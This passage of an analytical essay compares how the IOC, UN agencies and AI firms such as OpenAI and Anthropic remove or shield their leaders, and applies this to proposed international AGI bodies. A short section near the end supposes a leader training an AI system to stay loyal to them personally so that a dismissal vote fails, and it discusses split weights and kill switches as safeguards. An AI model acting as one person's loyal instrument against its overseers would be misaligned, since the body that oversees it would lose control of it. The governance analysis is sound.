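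ABC News reported from Lausanne that members resented the American pressure and meant to act on their own, much slower schedule, and they took nine months. An 82-member commission, IOC 2000, drew up the reforms. An official IOC history, *2000*, records that the President chaired the commission, so Samaranch oversaw the response to a crisis for which he had accepted responsibility. Thomas Bach, a German lawyer who later became IOC President, led one of the working groups.

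In December 1999 the Session approved all 50 of the commission's recommendations, most of them unanimously, according to Sportcal. Samaranch then testified to the House with the reforms already in place. The main changes were:

- The President could serve no more than twelve years. There had been no limit before.
- New members had to retire at 70 instead of 80, and all members had to seek re-election every eight years.
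- Up to 15 active athletes could become members.
- Members could no longer visit cities that were bidding for the Games.

The IOC also set up the ethics commission that Samaranch had promised in January. The lower age limit and the ban on visits were the most contested of these changes. Eight members voted against the age limit, although it did not apply to anyone who voted on it, because members elected before the end of that Session could still stay until 80. Samaranch finished his term and retired in July 2001, after 21 years as president.

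### How the reforms have worked

Five of the Ethics Commission's nine members come from outside the IOC, according to the IOC's *Ethics Commission*. Its chair, Patricia O'Brien, is a former head of the UN's legal office who has never been an IOC member (ANOC's *IOC Session re-elects a Vice-President, and elects three Executive Board members*). But the Session elects all nine, and the commission can only propose sanctions to the Executive Board. It would therefore have to send a case against the President to a Board that the President chairs, whereas FIFA's ethics committee suspended Sepp Blatter on its own authority.

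The IOC has acted against individual members since 1999, usually after outsiders had investigated them. Kim Un Yong of South Korea received only a warning that year, although he almost came to blows with Pound over the inquiry. He resigned in 2005, after a Korean court had convicted him of embezzlement and the Board had recommended his expulsion. The same year, the Session expelled Ivan Slavkov of Bulgaria, whom BBC reporters had secretly filmed discussing how to buy votes for an Olympic bid. These cases suggest that members will punish a colleague once the evidence is public. They are weaker evidence that the IOC would find such misconduct itself or act against a President.

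In October 2023, several members asked Bach, President since 2013, to stay beyond 2025. This would have required amending the 12-year term limit, which he had helped to draft, according to Reuters' *Olympics-IOC President Bach will not seek to stay on beyond 2025* (2024). An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast at a Session, and nobody outside the IOC could have blocked it.

Bach declined in August 2024, ten months after the request. The Inquisitor, a magazine critical of the IOC, argues that he could have ended the speculation at once, and that his hesitation encouraged other sports federations to loosen their own rules. The term limit held, probably in part because its wording was clear. FIFA's Council could decide that Infantino's first three years did not count, but Bach's supporters would have had to change the text openly. Still, the outcome depended largely on whether Bach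 wanted to stay.

The age limit has been easier to relax. Less than three weeks before Bach's announcement, the Session raised the number of members who can be exempt from it at any one time from five to ten. The IOC's *Allowing more flexibility for opening ceremony venues among approved changes* (2024) gives the purpose as continuity in leadership and governance.

In March 2025 the members elected Kirsty Coventry, a Zimbabwean former swimmer, as president with 49 of 97 votes in the first round. She had first joined the IOC as an athlete member, a category that the 1999 reforms created. The runner-up was Samaranch's son, whom the members had co-opted in 2001, the year his father retired.

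Coventry took over in June 2025, and Bach gave up his membership. A year later, according to The Inquisitor's *Jacques Rogge's late victory*, the Session reversed several of Bach's reforms without discussion or a dissenting vote, although he had largely hand-picked the members. A President who chooses the members evidently cannot count on controlling them after leaving office. Many of the same people had approved the reforms, which suggests that they tend to follow whoever is President.

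The President also has appointments to give out. Under the Charter, the President creates the IOC's commissions, chooses most of their members and can dissolve them. In October 2026 the IOC announced that it would replace many of these commissions with working groups (IOC, *Olympic Highlights Hub*, 2026), but the President appoints those too.

### Independence from governments and from everyone else

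The IOC argues that choosing its own members keeps governments out of sport. In June 2026 it changed its Charter to stress that it should ensure neutrality "at all times, free from governmental, cultural, societal or economic pressure", Reuters reported. The record partly supports this argument. In 1980 the Carter administration asked the IOC to move or cancel the Moscow Olympics after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the members unanimously refused. If they had been government delegates, Washington might have gathered a majority against the IOC's leaders, as it did against José Bustani at the chemical weapons organization in 2002.

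Co-option does not keep out people who work for governments, however. Coventry was Zimbabwe's sports minister when the members elected her President.

It also leaves people affected by the IOC's decisions without a vote on its leaders. In July 2026 the campaign group Global Athlete condemned the IOC's move to reinstate Russia and accused it of lowering its standards of accountability (Global Athlete's *IOC Decision to Reinstate Russia Marks a Fundamental Break from Olympic Values* (2026)). Athletes who agree can protest but cannot remove anyone. Competitors at the Games elect most of the Athletes' Commission, but its members join the IOC only if the Board proposes them and the Session accepts. After the 2026 Winter Games, 42 of the 106 IOC members were Olympians, according to ANOC, but most of those Olympians had not gained their seats through an athletes' vote.

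The IOC could let its Ethics Commission, most of whose members are already outsiders, suspend a President without the Board's approval. This would let outsiders check the President without giving any government a vote. FIFA's experience suggests that it would work only if the President had little influence over who sat on the commission.

Without such a check, the strongest outside pressure on the IOC in 1999 came from sponsors and one country's legislature. That pressure helped change the rules, but Samaranch stayed in office. The legislature's involvement was also the kind of government interference that co-option is supposed to prevent.

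## What the cases imply for bodies holding advanced AI in trust

Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each have a self-selecting group at the top that is supposed to act for everyone, as the IOC does. Researchers have also proposed treaty organizations that would build or supervise advanced AI on behalf of many states. All of these are AI trusteeship bodies, institutions that would control advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. Their designers, like the founders of the UN and the ICC, risk creating a head whom nobody can remove or one whom a single powerful government can remove at will.

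### Designs for an international body

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is unusually concrete and includes a draft treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, which states founded in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites. Scholars more often look to CERN or the wartime Manhattan Project as models, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that most uses of AGI are likely to be commercial, not scientific or military.

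Nine founding states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, would invest in the project and ban the largest training runs outside it. A board of governors would vote by equity. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

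The draft treaty has no clause on appointing or removing a head, and neither step is on its list of major decisions. The outcome of a vote on either would depend on which voting rule the governors applied.

| Rule for dismissing the head | Could the United States do it alone? | Could all the other members do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | Yes, with 52 per cent | No, with 48 per cent |
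| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | No | No |

The United States could therefore protect a head under either rule. At the World Bank in 2007, it had 16.4 per cent of the votes and needed allies to protect Paul Wolfowitz.

The project would also hire one or more companies to build the AI. A contractor's chief executive might have more influence over the system than the project's own head, but the governors could not dismiss that executive. They could only change contractors, which is a major decision.

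*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a body that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. The abstract describes a secure consortium with the collective support of its members, but does not mention a head or a way to remove one. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI systems. That could mean a weighted vote of governments, as at the World Bank, or an elected parliament, as in the EU. Those two institutions have treated their heads very differently.

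*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, also cites plans that rely on treaties and certification instead of a single project. These plans are often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues suggested "something like an IAEA" to inspect and restrict the most capable AI projects. They did not discuss who would lead it or how that person could lose the job.

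Copying the IAEA's rules would settle how an AI body appoints its head but not how it dismisses one. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference. The statute places the Director General under the Board's control but has no dismissal clause. In 2005 the Bush administration opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had told the Security Council before the invasion of Iraq that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States had no veto on the Board and found little support. It dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him. In 2002 the same administration had found enough votes to dismiss José Bustani as head of the OPCW.

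### OpenAI in November 2023

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes an alternative to an international body, in which companies with shareholders around the world would build AGI. The heads of these companies would answer to boards, and the board of one AI company has already tried to remove the company's head.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2023 it was developing ChatGPT through a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The six directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason.

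On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, whom the four also removed as chair of the board. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but named no incident. Staff and investors had about as little basis for judging the decision as the OPCW's members had when they voted on a "lack of confidence" in Bustani.

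Neither group had a vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. On 20 November it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

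The directors could have held out, but they would have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Late on 21 November they agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four who had dismissed him lost their seats. Wolfowitz's negotiations, by contrast, had ended with his own departure.

WilmerHale, the law firm that had investigated Kristalina Georgieva for the World Bank, later reviewed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. So the dismissal was valid, and no court or higher body overturned it. The directors reinstated Altman because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them.

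OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion.

Delaware's attorney general announced that OpenAI's foundation alone would appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The foundation also keeps a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of the reorganization, calls the power to appoint directors exclusive but does not use that word for the power to remove them. If shareholders share the power to remove directors, they could threaten those who turned against a chief executive.

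The supervising board and the board it supervises also share members. Altman sat on both when the reorganization took effect, and the OpenAI Foundation later appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run large banks, to both. Directors who have approved a decision for the company are unlikely to overrule it for the foundation. The new structure also doesn't rule out a repeat of 2023, since employees can still threaten to leave.

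### Who can remove Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to supply that accountability. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

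Trustees answer mainly to one another. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and the sitting trustees make appointments by majority vote, according to the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering, cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees can therefore remove a colleague by letting the term expire. Anthropic has some influence but no vote. In January 2026 it said that trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, and the prospectus requires them to notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

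People other than the trustees may be able to change the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's legal designers explained that a supermajority of shareholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" and said the required majority would grow over time.

For years outsiders could not check how this worked. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no mechanism for overriding the trust in the company's charter as of early October 2026, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

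Four days later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator. Under the new structure, one special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Employees receive another class of shares, which can vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That power might not let them replace an individual trustee, but it would mean the trustees can act against the founders only while the employees support them or stay neutral.

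Employees at Anthropic might also settle a dispute over the chief executive by electing or keeping one director, whereas in a similar dispute at OpenAI the staff had to threaten to leave. The founders can elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If those three opposed a dismissal, the trust would need all four of its own directors. But one of those four seats has a special rule, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees.

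These rules have yet to face a real conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from OpenAI's case that the real distribution of power in an AI company may not match its documents. The founders' influence should also decline, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of its seats will come up for election each year.

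### Which means of resistance carry over

A veto that protects the head from removal would work in an AI body as it does at the UN, because it depends only on the voting rules. The voting shares Forethought proposes would give the United States such a veto.

The OpenAI foundation's board and Anthropic's trustees already choose their own members, but this self-selection does not protect the two companies' chief executives equally. At the IOC, the President chairs the board that proposes new members. OpenAI had a similar arrangement in 2025, when its chief executive sat on the foundation's board. Anthropic's chief executive has no vote on the trustees, so self-selection there mainly protects the trustees themselves.

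Electors are likely to become too loyal to the head of any body that, like FIFA, has benefits to hand out. Under Forethought's design, countries that respect the ban on outside training would receive a share of the profits and access to the AI, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade. A head who decided which countries qualified would have far more to offer than Gianni Infantino has. Forethought leaves that decision to a two-thirds vote of the governors, which removes most of the danger, though the head's staff would presumably still prepare the evidence on each country.

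In many UN agencies, the head has control over investigators, and this weakness would probably be worse in an AI organization. Investigators there might need to know what the head had asked a model to do, and the engineers who could retrieve and interpret the records of those requests would work for the head. An outside investigator would need independent access to the records, which has no equivalent in the earlier cases.

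### Where the precedents run out

Past heads mostly depended on their members' money, and the American threat to withhold dues helped to remove Bustani. A body that sold access to the world's most capable AI could do without dues. FIFA and the IOC, which earn their own income, are better precedents for it than the OPCW. Both still depended on sponsors and broadcasters, and an AI body would depend on a supply of chips. Forethought lists a refusal to supply chips, or the machines that make them, among the threats that could bring the United States into a joint project. The same threat might work against a head who refused to leave, but this is conjecture.

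The greatest difference between these cases and a body holding advanced AI is control of the asset. When Bustani and Sepp Blatter lost their powers, neither had a machine that would keep following his instructions. The head of an AI body might have trained a system to follow his or her instructions, or might hold the only credentials, and a vote to dismiss that person might then have no effect. None of the heads from Trygve Lie to Karim Khan could have tried this, so their cases provide no evidence that it would happen, and the worry has to rest on arguments about AI systems.

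Forethought's design includes safeguards that would make it harder for a head to disobey. The rules for the AI's behaviour should prevent it from being loyal to any one person or country. Each founding member would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The leaders of every founding state would also have kill switches for the data centres. Forethought intends the split weights and the switches mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would restrain a disobedient head too. However, if any one government could use the switches alone, it could threaten to stop the whole project over a dispute about who should lead it.

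Members of a body with a monopoly on advanced AI would also lose the threat of leaving, which UEFA used against Infantino's investment plan. States in MAGIC would have promised not to develop advanced AI anywhere else, so a boycott would leave them without any.

Staff influence is harder to predict. Employees helped to force out Wolfowitz and to bring back Altman, so the designers of a removal rule cannot assume which side staff will take. Employees have power because they are hard to replace, and a walkout would do less damage if AI systems did most of an organization's work. Staff would then be less able to force a chief executive out or to bring back one who had been dismissed.

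Speed may matter more for these bodies than in any earlier case. Forethought thinks that being able to pause AI development for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. If so, a procedure as slow as the one against Khan could finish after the most important decisions had been made. A power to suspend the head at once, like the one FIFA's ethics committee used on Blatter, would then be more useful than a well-drafted power to dismiss.

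### When removal is too easy

A quick and simple removal rule would also make it easier for a powerful state to take over the office. The United States needed 47 other governments to vote with it to remove Bustani. Under a simple majority in Forethought's design, it would need no other government's vote. Forethought requires a wider vote for the most important decisions because it wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But one government could still dismiss the person carrying out those decisions.

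Governments would also be more tempted to seek control over the head of an AI monopoly. Dismissing Bustani rid Washington of an inconvenient inspector, but controlling such a person might give a government influence over a system that every other member depended on.

Treating dismissal as a major decision would stop the United States from dismissing a head on its own. But the United States would keep its veto, and might use it to protect a head who was secretly working in its interest. Requiring proof of misconduct would help only if someone independent of both the head and the governments established the facts. The ICC never fully managed this in Khan's case.

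A rule that counted founding states instead of equity would come closer to guarding against both dangers. If any six of the nine could dismiss the head, no single government could force or prevent a dismissal. It would be hard to get the United States to accept this rule, because its allies could dismiss the head over its objection even though it would hold more than half the votes on everything else and host half the computing power. Forethought puts political feasibility first among its criteria, and gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes for that reason.

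The United States stayed in the IAEA after failing to prevent ElBaradei's third term, which is some evidence that it can tolerate such a rule. But the IAEA has no control over American nuclear weapons, whereas this project would own the most powerful AI in the United States.
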